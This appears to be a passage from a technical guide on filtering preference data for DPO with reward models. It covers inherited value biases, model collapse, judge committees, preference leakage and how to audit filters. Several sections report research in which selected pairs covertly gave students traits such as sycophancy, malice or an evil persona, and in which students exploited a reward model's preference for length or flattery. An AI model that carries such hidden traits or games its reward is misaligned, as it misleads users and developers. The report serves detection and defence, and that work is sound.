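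Correcting one bias may leave another in place or strengthen it. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reports that a student trained to exploit only a reward model's preference for length also became more flattering, and that one trained to exploit only its preference for flattery also wrote longer answers. Balancing the lengths of the kept pairs therefore does not guarantee that the filter has stopped selecting for flattery. Balancing may also remove a useful signal, since the paper notes that part of the link between length and reward reflects real information in the longer answers. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) lists bold text among five stylistic features that can also raise scores.

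### Preferences inherited from the base model

Some of a reward model's preferences come from pretraining rather than preference training. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) traced differences between reward models to their base models.

The study covered ten public reward models from the RewardBench leaderboard, six built on Llama 3 models and four on Gemma 2. Each model scored single words as answers to 54 variants of questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Half of the variants were about the worst thing instead. Psychologists had already sorted many of the words into agency words, such as "success" and "freedom", which concern individual goals, and communion words, such as "love" and "friends", which concern relationships.

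The Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. On questions about the worst thing, the pattern reversed, as it should if the models differ in what they value. The difference was medium-sized (a Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43, or about four-tenths of a standard deviation between the averages). On average, the ten highest-scoring words for a Gemma-based model included five communion words and no agency words, while those for a Llama-based model included 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words.

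The same split appeared in the probabilities that the underlying language models assigned to the words, before and after instruction tuning. The team also compared instruction-tuned Llama and Gemma models of different sizes in 21 combinations. Llama leaned towards "freedom" and Gemma towards "love" in all of them, and the difference generally grew with model size.

#### The controlled training runs

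Public reward models differ in more than their base models, so the team trained its own from Llama 3.2 3B Instruct and Gemma 2 2B Instruct, using the same data, loss and training settings for both. It trained one pair of models on about 77,000 comparisons from the Skywork dataset. It trained others on 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 or 106,000 comparisons from a second dataset that didn't overlap with the first.

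The gap between the Llama and Gemma models was widest at the start of training. On the Skywork data, it narrowed over the first 4,000 steps and then stopped narrowing, although training continued to about 9,600 steps. The source of the data had little effect on the gap, which became small in these runs only after training on roughly 100,000 comparisons or more.

That figure is not a safe level in general. In an exploratory run, a reward model built on Qwen2.5 3B favoured communion even more than the Gemma-based one did, and it still differed from the Llama-based one at the largest amount of data. Two public reward models trained by other researchers, one built on Gemma and one on Llama, still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 comparisons. Their training method deliberately preserves some of the base model's abilities, which may also preserve its preferences. Christian and colleagues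 tested only two dimensions of value in these runs, agency and communion, and reducing inherited preferences across many dimensions may take more data.

The experiments measure scores for single words, while a filter scores whole answers. Earlier work by some of the same researchers found similar patterns in high-scoring responses of several words. Together, these results indicate the direction of the inherited preference, but not how much it would shift a dataset of long answers.

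#### When the teacher and the filter share a base

A teacher and a reward model built on the same base model apply the same preference twice, once in writing the answers and once in filtering them. Suppose that 60% of a teacher's answers to requests for life advice stress independence and the rest stress relationships, and that both kinds are equally good. A filter built on the same base keeps 60% of the first kind and 40% of the second, so 69% of the remaining answers stress independence. A neutral filter would leave the share at 60%, and one with the opposite preference of the same strength would lower it to 50%.

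None of the kept answers is wrong, so this shift is separate from false agreement. Counting disagreements between the teacher and the reward model won't detect it either, because the two disagree least where their preferences match. A filter built on a different base model brings different inherited preferences, which may or may not offset the teacher's.

The student can be a third source of the same preference. As Christian and colleagues point out, preference training keeps a student close to its starting point, so the preferences it inherited from pretraining tend to survive, and the reward model then adds its own inherited preferences. In Yu and colleagues' WildChat experiment, a Llama model was both teacher and student, and the scorer, ArmoRM, is one of the six Llama-based reward models that Christian and colleagues tested. Yu and colleagues used benchmarks of general helpfulness, which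 would not show a shift from one acceptable value to another.

### Traits carried by the choice of pairs

*Subliminal Effects in Your Data* (Aden-Ali, Golowich et al., 2026) showed that selecting a subset of ordinary preference pairs can also give a student a trait that, unlike a preference for length or flattery, has no visible connection to the data. Depending on the subset, students came to prefer a particular animal, replied in Spanish although the dataset contained no Spanish, or took on the persona of an evil ruler.

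The team wrote no new data for these experiments. According to lecture notes by Syla and Li (2026), they removed pairs directly related to the target trait and tested the students without any instruction to show the trait. A subset chosen with one model also produced the trait in students from other model families.

A reward model can pass a preference to the student through many weak correlations that add up. For example, the difference between two answers about tax forms may push a student very slightly towards or away from mentioning owls. In an unselected dataset, most of these pushes cancel. If each of 10,000 pairs pushes by one unit in a random direction, the total is typically around 100 units. But if a subset contains 5,000 pairs that all push the same way, the total is 5,000 units. Reading the pairs does not reveal this, because each pair's push is too small to notice.

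This transfer occurs between model families, unlike an earlier result reported by Anthropic. In those experiments, a teacher with a favourite animal wrote lists of numbers, and students trained on the numbers acquired the same favourite, but the traits did not pass reliably between different base models. Using a teacher and a student from different families therefore gives some protection against patterns in what the teacher writes, but not against patterns in the choice of which pairs to keep.

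Later work has reproduced the effect. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that DPO on selected pairs strengthened the target trait compared with DPO on a random subset. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) found that, unexpectedly, the trait became stronger when they raised DPO's β, which holds the student closer to its reference model. At a low β, the student barely acquired the trait. Keeping the student close to its reference model therefore doesn't prevent the effect, and the same subset can be harmless or have a clear effect depending on the training settings.

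In these experiments, the researchers chose pairs to promote a specific trait. A reward model used for ordinary filtering ranks pairs by something close to quality, and its accidental correlations with an unrelated trait may be too weak to matter. The results show that selection alone can pass on a trait, but they do not measure how often ordinary quality filtering does so. Traits that the reward model consistently favours, such as a confident tone, are more likely to reach the student.

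### Repeated rounds

Many pipelines run more than once, with the trained student serving as the next teacher and the same reward model filtering its answers. A mild preference in the reward model then compounds. Suppose half of the first teacher's answers have some feature, and the filter keeps these answers 1.5 times as often as the others. If each student reproduces the mix it was trained on, the feature's share rises to 60% after one round, 69% after two and 88% after five.

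Training repeatedly on model-written data also risks model collapse. Each generation of models learns from a limited sample of the previous one's output, so errors accumulate, rare kinds of answer disappear and quality falls. Filtering is a common remedy. In the theory, a verifier is anything that accepts or rejects synthetic examples, such as a reward model with a threshold.

#### How good the verifier has to be

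Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, answered this question for a simple task in which a model sorts points into two classes. A generator labels the points and gets a share p of them wrong. The verifier keeps a correctly labelled point with probability φ and a wrongly labelled one with probability ψ, independently for each point. A new classifier then trains on what remains. With unlimited data, the outcome switches abruptly when p reaches the breakdown point

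p* = 1 / (1 + ψ/φ).

The new classifier is as good as any classifier can be if p is below p*, but it learns the exact opposite of the true labels if p is above p*. The condition p < p* is equivalent to pψ < (1 − p)φ, which means correct labels outnumber wrong ones among the points the verifier keeps.

Without a filter, the breakdown point is 0.5, and with a perfect verifier it is 1. A verifier that errs on 20% of points, whether or not the generator's label is correct, has φ = 0.8 and ψ = 0.2, so it can tolerate a generator that is wrong up to 80% of the time. Shared errors lower the breakdown point. If the generator also errs on 20% of points and the correlation between its errors and the verifier's is 0.5, φ is 0.9 and ψ is 0.6. A verifier with these rates has a breakdown point of 0.6.

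These limits look generous because they assume unlimited data, which averages out the remaining errors. In simulations with finite data, results with a weak verifier were best at around 10,000 selected examples and got worse with more. Generating and filtering more data may therefore not keep helping a developer who has such a verifier.

The team then trained small transformers to compute the eigenvalues of 5 × 5 matrices, a task with exact answers. The generator, trained on 200,000 examples, was right to within 1% on 20.2% of matrices. It often produced a right answer that it did not rank first. When it generated 50 candidates per matrix, at least one was right for 60.4% of matrices, but the candidate it gave the highest probability was right for only 19.2%.

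A new model trained on 10 million unfiltered answers did worse than the generator. Filtering with a perfect verifier almost doubled accuracy. The team also tried noisy verifiers that kept every correct answer and a fixed share of the wrong ones. With 10 million examples, the new model overtook the generator at a p* of about 0.65, which means the verifier let through just over half of the wrong answers. The paper describes this as close to the theory's prediction, but the match is rough because the generator's error rate was about 80%.

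The other experiment used news summaries and is closer to preference data, because a summary can be better or worse without being right or wrong. Llama 2 7B learnt from an eighth of a dataset of 307,000 articles with human summaries and then summarised all the articles. Three methods selected the best of these summaries for training a new model:

- The perfect verifier compared each summary with the human one and kept those with the most words in common.
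- A fine-tuned Llama 3 model, which wrote better summaries than the generator, kept those to which it gave the highest probability.
- The generator itself did the same with its own probabilities.

The perfect verifier did best, producing a better model with an eighth of the summaries than training on all the human summaries did. The generator's own selection also improved the model, but selection by Llama 3 was little better than choosing at random. The stronger model was the worse verifier, and p*, which the team had adapted to graded scores, predicted this before any training. However, Llama 3 selected by probability and had no training as a judge, so the result does not show that a stronger reward model would fail too. Self-selection probably worked because it favoured summaries that are easy to learn from and because the pool included articles the generator had not trained on.

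#### Early gains and where they lead

Feng and colleagues' theory covers a single round of filtering and assumes that each synthetic example is either right or wrong. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies many rounds with a consistently biased verifier. It uses linear regression, where the aim is to estimate the unknown coefficients θ* from observations that follow y = xᵀθ* + noise.

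The verifier has its own idea of the answer, centred on a point θ_c. It accepts an observation if y lies close enough to the value xᵀθ_c that this centre predicts, and it returns only yes or no. The distance between θ_c and θ* is the verifier's bias, and the width of the accepted range determines how selective it is. The procedure runs as follows:

1. Estimate θ from a limited set of real observations.
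2. Use the estimate to generate synthetic observations.
3. Discard those that the verifier rejects.
4. Estimate θ again from the accepted synthetic observations alone, and return to step 2.

Filtering has two effects on the estimate. It removes synthetic observations that stray far from the verifier's centre, which reduces the random error left over from the small real dataset, and it pulls the estimate towards θ_c, which adds bias. For one coefficient, measured in units of the noise variance and leaving out a small remainder, the expected squared error after one round is

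m₂/n₁ + m₁² + (m₁m₃ + m₂²)/μ²,

compared with 1/μ² before it. Here n₁ is the number of accepted synthetic observations and μ² grows with the amount of real data. The factor m₂ lies between 0 and 1 and becomes smaller as the filter removes more of the random error. The terms m₁ and m₃ come from the verifier's bias and are zero if it has none.

With μ² = 100, m₂ = 0.7 and n₁ = 800, the error from real data alone is 0.01. An unbiased verifier lowers it to about 0.006, and any n₁ above 137 would bring some improvement. If m₁ is 0.05, the error is about 0.008 (ignoring the small term with m₃), which is still an improvement, but if m₁ is 0.1, it is about 0.016, which is worse than using real data alone. The more real data the developer starts with, the less random error there is to remove and the less bias the verifier can have before filtering increases the error.

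Over many rounds, the balance changes. Yi and colleagues prove that the influence of the starting estimate shrinks by a constant factor each time:

E‖θ_k − θ_c‖² ≤ ρ^(2k) E‖θ_0 − θ_c‖² + a term for sampling noise,

where θ_k is the estimate after k rounds and ρ is below 1. With ρ = 0.9, only 1.5% of the original squared distance from the verifier's centre remains after 20 rounds. The noise term vanishes if each round uses more synthetic data than the last, without limit. The estimate then converges to θ_c, whatever the real data showed. A more selective verifier gets there sooner, but the destination is the same.

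The final squared error is therefore the square of the verifier's bias. The rounds reduce the error overall if this is smaller than the error of the first estimate, but any early gains reverse if it is larger. A developer cannot predict the outcome from an improvement in the first few rounds, because both outcomes begin with the same reduction in random error. Without a verifier, more synthetic data can keep the error bounded, but nothing moves the estimate towards the true value.

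#### Experiments over many rounds

In a simulated regression with a biased verifier, the estimate reached the verifier's centre after 60 rounds, as predicted. The team also trained an image generator on 500 handwritten digits, then retrained it for 40 rounds on its own output. A discriminator, a model trained to tell real images from synthetic ones, kept the most realistic 10% of the output for each digit. On FID, an image-quality measure where lower is better, the best retrained model reached 21.17, compared with 17.56 for a generator trained on 60,000 real images. Retraining without filtering made the images much worse.

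The strongest discriminator was trained on all 60,000 real images, so it added information that the generator had never had. Discriminators trained on fewer images led to smaller gains, an earlier plateau or even a decline. The improvement depended on the information the verifier had that the generator lacked. This supports using an external reward model trained on human comparisons, and is a reason to expect less from one trained on the teacher's own labels.

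In a text experiment, a 135-million-parameter language model summarised news articles over 15 rounds of retraining. Filtering raised its score at first, but the score then levelled off. Retraining without filtering brought no clear improvement. The filter compared each summary with a human one, so it was again close to a perfect verifier. None of these experiments used DPO or a reward model with known biases. Language also has no single correct θ*, so the theory is more useful for predicting the direction of change than its size.

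Convergence can also reduce variety. In *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026) analysed a verifier with access to only a narrow part of the real data, such as one hospital's records. In each round, a model generates samples from a normal distribution and the verifier keeps those nearest to its preferred point. The samples' average moves to that point and their variance shrinks to zero, until all the samples are alike.

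Earlier work had found that adding each round's output to the existing data, rather than replacing that data, prevents collapse. When the data was selected towards a fixed point, collapse still happened, but more slowly, following a power law in the number of rounds. The original data stays in the pool but makes up a shrinking share of it. As a partial remedy, Qiao and colleagues had several institutions build a shared reference without exchanging their raw data. Selecting against this broader reference preserved more variety than selecting against any single institution's reference.

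## Choosing a reward model and checking its work

How well a filter works depends on how often the reward model errs on the teacher's pairs and how much its errors overlap with the teacher's. No leaderboard reports either number for a particular teacher. A developer can use public benchmarks to decide which reward models to try, then estimate both numbers for each from a few hundred of the teacher's pairs with trusted labels.

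*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) warns that benchmark accuracy can mislead when the prompts and answers in training differ substantially from those in the benchmark. The paper is about reinforcement learning, but filtering has the same problem because the filter scores only one teacher model's answers to one set of prompts.

A reward model's score can vary widely between benchmarks. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, a public scalar model, scored 94.3 on RewardBench, for years the standard test of reward models. On the harder RewardBench 2, where a model usually has to pick the one good answer out of four, Malik and colleagues measured an average of 75.8. The model scored only 40.3 on the prompts with exact instructions, such as avoiding the letter u, where guessing would give 25. *Libra* (2025) tested whether reward models can tell if a single answer to a mathematics problem is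 correct, and the same model reached 55.1%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing.

The format of the Libra test explains part of that last result, because the test applied one cutoff to all problems, and this model's scores need not be comparable across problems. A chosen-quality filter also requires comparable scores, but an agreement filter doesn't. The developer should therefore test a reward model with the same rule they plan to use for filtering or reweighting.

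The best base model and training data also depend on the task. When Malik and colleagues trained their own reward models, those built on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 did better at mathematics than those built on 70-billion-parameter Llama models. One public training set helped most with safety and another with factual accuracy. Choosing the base model by task can conflict with the advice to use a different one from the teacher's. A reward model built on a different base inherits different values, but changing model family does little to reduce false agreement, so a large advantage in accuracy on the task should usually take priority.

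### Whether benchmark scores predict usefulness

Libra provides the best direct evidence because its reward models labelled data for DPO. Each student model wrote four answers to each mathematics problem. Seven reward models marked the answers right or wrong without seeing the solutions, and each training pair combined an answer marked right with one marked wrong. For both students, the more accurate the reward model was on the Libra benchmark, the more the student improved. The most accurate reward model (81.7%) raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen student from 39.2% to 43.3% on the AIME 2025 competition and an 8-billion-parameter Llama student from 30.7% to 35.4%. Even this reward model accepted a quarter of the wrong answers in the benchmark.

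The benchmark closely matched the task, unlike most benchmarks. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compared RewardBench with the average of seven benchmarks. It also used four of the reward models to train students by reinforcement learning. Before this training, the Llama student averaged 33.2 on four chat benchmarks and the Qwen student averaged 40.0.

| Reward model | RewardBench | Average of seven benchmarks | Llama student | Qwen student |
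|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older Skywork, Llama 8B | 93.1 | 69.1 | 31.6 | 45.9 |
| Older Skywork, Gemma 27B | 94.3 | 71.2 | 34.4 | 49.0 |
| Skywork V2, Qwen 4B | 93.4 | 77.8 | 38.2 | 50.2 |
| Skywork V2, Llama 8B | 96.4 | 85.8 | 40.9 | 52.3 |

The seven-benchmark average ranks the four models in the same order as the students' results. RewardBench alone would have ranked the older Gemma model above the better V2 Qwen model. Four models from one developer are a small sample, but the comparison supports using several benchmarks rather than one.

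Two reward models can also score almost the same on several benchmarks and still produce students of very different quality. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two judges that write out their reasoning, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, whose accuracies differed by at most 0.6 points on three benchmarks. Reinforcement learning with Qwen3-14B as the judge steadily improved an 8-billion-parameter student, but with RRM-32B as the judge, the student's performance collapsed.

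The team then examined the judges' reasons. In the published example, a judge correctly prefers a sympathetic reply to a cold one, but only because the sympathetic reply has bullet points. On HelpSteer3, a set of human comparisons, 59.0% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts came with reasons that did not match a reference explanation, compared with 40.0% for Qwen3-14B. Gemini 3 Pro prepared the references and checked the matches, so these rates partly measure agreement with Gemini. Qwen3-14B also belongs to the student's model family, which may have helped. Malik and colleagues found that reinforcement learning works better when the reward model and the student share a lineage.

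A filter is less exposed to this failure because the student can't adapt its answers to the judge during training. Still, a judge that relies on bullet points to recognize good answers will do badly when the teacher uses them in both good and bad ones. If the scorer is a prompted judge, reading its explanations for a few dozen pairs is an easy way to notice this.

Reported correlations between benchmark scores and downstream results vary widely. The 0.87 that Malik and colleagues found for best-of-16 selection is at the high end. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests individual users' preferences, reports a rank correlation of only 0.26 with best-of-N selection and 0.37 with PPO. For two older benchmarks, it reports correlations between 0.03 and 0.14. These values are consistent with a ranking of just six models, which would make them very uncertain. The 113 models that Malik and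 colleagues tested include many weak ones, and separating weak models from strong ones is easier than ranking the strongest. Benchmarks are therefore better for ruling out candidates than for choosing between the last two or three.

### Checks that need no opinion

When a program can check an answer, a few lines of code make a better filter than a large reward model. The program can compare a final number with the known solution, run code against tests, or search a text for a forbidden letter. For RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues used such programs to decide whether answers followed exact instructions, the category in which many reward models did worst.

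These checks can also miss errors. A solution with faulty reasoning passes if its final number is right, and a program with bugs passes if the test suite doesn't cover them. But the teacher's wording preferences don't affect these checks, so their errors are less likely to coincide with the teacher's.

Developers can also use checkable prompts to measure a reward model's accuracy. If a tenth of the prompts have known answers, the developer can compare the reward model's rankings with those answers to estimate its error rate and how strongly its errors correlate with the teacher's. These estimates hold only for similar prompts, and provide little information about how well the reward model judges tone or tact.

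### Committees

A majority vote among reward models removes errors that only a minority of them make. If each model errs on 20% of pairs and the errors are independent, the vote errs on 10.4% of pairs with three models, 5.8% with five and 2.0% with nine.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured how far real judges fall short of this. Nine language models from seven families each labelled 1,000 items from three datasets, judging whether one statement follows from others or best explains them. Each item also had 100 human labels. The models also judged 1,000 preference pairs from RewardBench.

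The calculation uses a formula from survey sampling. If one vote has variance v, the average of k independent votes has variance v/k. If the errors of any two voters have correlation ρ, the variance rises to v[1 + (k − 1)ρ]/k. The number of independent votes that would give the same variance is therefore

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

On the main dataset, the average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth 2.18 independent votes. The first five alone were worth 1.96. At this correlation, adding more judges could not raise the total above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. On the preference pairs, the correlation was 0.44 and the nine judges were worth 1.99 votes.

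The judges' majority vote was right on 92.7% of the preference pairs, while the best single judge was right on 95.5%. If the judges had kept the same individual accuracies but made independent errors, their majority vote would have been right on 99.5%. On the main dataset, all nine judges agreed on 319 items and were still wrong on 9.1% of them, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent.

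Choosing judges from different companies did not solve the problem. The three most correlated pairs, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all combined models from different families. When Kohli kept only the most accurate judge from each family, the remaining seven were together worth 1.93 votes. Asking the judges to reason before answering raised the correlation from 0.39 to 0.46.

*SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labels for online shopping data, applied the same formula to 21 judge configurations and found about 2.6 effective votes. The correlation was 0.53 within families and 0.34 across them, so a new family added more than a new prompt. The panel beat every individual judge, unlike most of Kohli's panels.

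Even where the best judge beats the panel's majority vote, a developer needs labelled data to identify that judge. On Kohli's main dataset, the average judge was wrong on 32.5% of items and the majority vote on 28.0%, so voting protects a developer without labels against choosing a poor judge. A developer with labels can test whether the panel is more accurate than its best member.

A committee of six reward models did well in PrefCleanBench, but it would be worth about 1.9 independent votes if its members were as correlated as Kohli's judges were on preference pairs. Yeh and Li chose the six for their RewardBench results. Liu and colleagues found that 16 of the 20 highest-scoring models on that leaderboard either came from the same base model, directly or indirectly, or were trained on very similar data.

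### Anchoring the filter in human labels

Liu and colleagues started with 40 million public preference pairs and kept 26 million to train the Skywork-Reward-V2 models. These are reward models, not student models, but the method is a detailed example of how a limited number of human labels can guide a large automatic filter.

The first stage ran for eight rounds and produced roughly a million pairs:

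1. People labelled a set of "gold" pairs. They could use search engines, run code and consult language models, but had to make the final decision themselves.
2. Language models labelled a larger "silver" set.
3. The team trained a reward model on the silver pairs and tested it on the gold ones.
4. For each gold pair, the team searched the unlabelled pool for similar pairs, up to eight if the reward model had ranked the gold pair wrongly and fewer the more confidently it had ranked it correctly.
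5. Language models labelled the new pairs after seeing similar gold pairs as examples, and the next round began.

The second stage covered the remaining tens of millions of pairs without further human labelling. It used the best reward model from the first stage and a gold model trained only on human-verified pairs. One rule kept a pair's label if the best first-stage model agreed with it, and otherwise left the decision to a group of language models. A stricter rule kept a pair only if its label agreed with the gold model and with either the first-stage model or the language models. About 5 million pairs passed the stricter rule without new labelling.

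To test what the human labels contributed, the team repeated the first stage with only the reward model and language models as filters. The table gives the average benchmark score of a reward model trained on the data from all eight rounds.

| Training data | Without swapped pairs | With rejected pairs added, labels swapped |
|---|---|---|
| No filtering | 72.2 | not tested |
| Filtered without human guidance | 74.2 | 74.5 |
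| Filtered with human guidance | 79.0 | 83.0 |

In a smaller test of a single round, filtering with language models alone added 0.1 points, while human filtering added 2.3. Results also depended on how the annotators worked. The reward model improved by 0.4 points when they saw only the conversation and the two answers, by 1.1 when they also had a description of what a good answer needed, and by 3.2 when they followed the full protocol, which included outside tools.

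The team then had people check samples of the pairs that different second-stage filters had kept or swapped.

| Filter | Human agreement with kept labels | Human agreement with swapped labels |
|---|---|---|
| Older Skywork, Llama 8B | 69% | 57% |
| Older Skywork, Gemma 27B | 72% | 61% |
| Both older models | 71% | 60% |
| Best first-stage model | 78% | 79% |
| Gold model | 84% | 88% |
| Best first-stage model and gold model | 86% | 92% |

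Combining the two older models was no better than using the Gemma model alone, as expected, since the two older models are related and make similar errors. The last column may also explain why swapping labels worked here but usually failed in PrefCleanBench. When people agree with 92% of the swaps, swapping corrects far more labels than it damages. At 60% agreement, four in ten swapped pairs end up wrong, so it is safer to remove all the pairs than to swap them.

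The benefit could be smaller for a student trained with DPO. A reward model only has to learn which answer is better, but a student also learns to write like the chosen answers, and neither second-stage rule requires those answers to be good.

### Auditing a sample by hand

A developer can run the same kind of check on any filter by labelling one random sample of the pairs it kept and another of those it removed. The developer should shuffle the two samples together and hide the original labels and reward scores, so that whoever labels the pairs can't simply confirm them.

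Suppose the readers find 18 wrong labels in 300 kept pairs. The estimated noise rate among kept pairs is then 6%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3.8% to 9.3%. Halving the interval's width would take about four times as many pairs.

Suppose also that half of the 300 removed pairs turn out to have wrong labels. As shares of the full dataset, about 4% of pairs are wrong and kept, 16% are wrong and removed, and 16% are correct and removed. Adding these up in two ways gives both models' error rates:

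- The teacher was wrong on 4% + 16% = 20% of pairs.
- The reward model was wrong on the 4% that it wrongly accepted and the 16% that it wrongly rejected, also 20%.

If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of pairs. The audit found the same rate, so the error correlation is close to zero.

If the filter had kept 84% of the pairs and 43 of the 300 kept labels had been wrong, the same calculation would give 20% errors for each model but a correlation of 0.5. In both cases half of the removed pairs have wrong labels, so auditing only the removed pairs would not reveal the difference.

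Readers' mistakes limit what an audit can show. Liu and colleagues found that people working without language-model tools agreed with the gold labels on 81% of objective pairs and 76% of subjective ones. Readers who err on 20% of pairs would report about 24% noise in a dataset where the true rate is 6%. A small audit with clear criteria, outside tools and a second reader for disputed pairs is more useful than a large, hasty one. Liu and colleagues estimate a cost of $0.10 to $0.70 per pair, so 600 pairs would cost $60 to $420.

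Readers should also be able to mark a pair as a tie, as two bad answers or as having a faulty prompt. Otherwise they have to judge the labels on these pairs as simply right or wrong, and the developer may conclude that the filter needs a better reward model when it needs a different rule.

### A fair comparison

An audit checks the accuracy of the labels, but only training a student on the filtered data can show whether the filter improves it. That student needs to be compared with one trained on the unfiltered data and another trained on a random subset the same size as the filtered set, like the random 40% that Huang and colleagues used.

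*Atla Selene Mini* (2025), which introduces a small judge model, made this comparison on several training datasets, for example between 20,000 examples chosen by a reward model and 20,000 chosen at random. Filtering clearly helped on some datasets and had less effect on others, and the paper used these results to decide which ones to filter.

A filter's apparent gain may also be due to chance. On a test with 805 prompts, such as AlpacaEval 2, a win rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 3.5 points, not counting differences between training runs. Many reported gains from filtering are smaller than that, so a convincing test needs several runs or more prompts.

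The judge that grades the student models should be unrelated to both the teacher and the filter. Otherwise its grades can be biased, a problem Li and colleagues call preference leakage. This can happen when the judge and the model that generated the training data are the same, when one is a fine-tuned version of the other or was trained on its output, or when both belong to the same family.

If a student wins half of its comparisons on average across two judges, the same-model leakage score of 23.6% means that it wins 61.8% under the related judge and 38.2% under the other.

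The lower score with DPO, 5.2%, is equivalent to win rates of 52.6% and 47.4%. The judge in that experiment had also supplied the preference labels for training, so its role was similar to that of a filter's reward model that a developer reuses to grade the student. A five-point difference is large enough to make a useless filter look successful.

The bias is hard to avoid by other means. It grew in proportion to the share of synthetic data and had no threshold below which it disappeared. The judges could not reliably recognise text from their own students, although a small trained classifier told three students apart with 82.4% accuracy. Rewriting the answers in a neutral style lowered the bias score for one pair of models from 17.5% to 9.0%, which suggests that much of the bias comes from style.

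If no unrelated judge is available, the developer can correct a related one with human labels. Calibrating the judge on a held-out set reduced a measure of its bias from 17.8 to 7.3, but instructing it to be fair did not help. Human comparisons and tasks with checkable answers avoid this bias more directly.

### Looking for effects that no pair reveals

Filtering can shift the kept data towards long or flattering answers, and an audit of individual labels won't show this. Comparing the kept pairs with a random subset on length, use of lists, expressions of doubt and task type will reveal the most visible shifts. For traits without a visible sign, *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* offers SALVE, an experimental method meant to express what a dataset teaches as a readable prompt.

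SALVE leaves the language model's weights unchanged and replaces its system prompt (the instructions it receives before a conversation) with adjustable vectors. It tunes these vectors to lower the DPO loss on the dataset, then has the model write out its system prompt in words. SALVE builds this text sentence by sentence, keeping the versions that give the lowest loss.

The researchers tested SALVE on sets of 25,000 ordinary preference pairs, selected with Aden-Ali and colleagues' method to make students sycophantic or malicious. Another language model read each prompt SALVE recovered and guessed how training would change the student's behaviour. For almost all of the five student models, at least one of three runs produced a prompt that clearly pointed to the hidden trait. Prompts recovered from random pairs almost never did.

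SALVE has so far worked on datasets built to carry a strong trait, and an ordinary quality filter may leave a much weaker one. A single prompt can also miss every effect except the most prominent one. Some recovered prompts contain invented details, such as a mention of carbohydrates in a prompt about flattery. Developers who use SALVE should therefore run it several times on both the filtered data and a random subset, then test the student for any trait that appears only in the filtered data.
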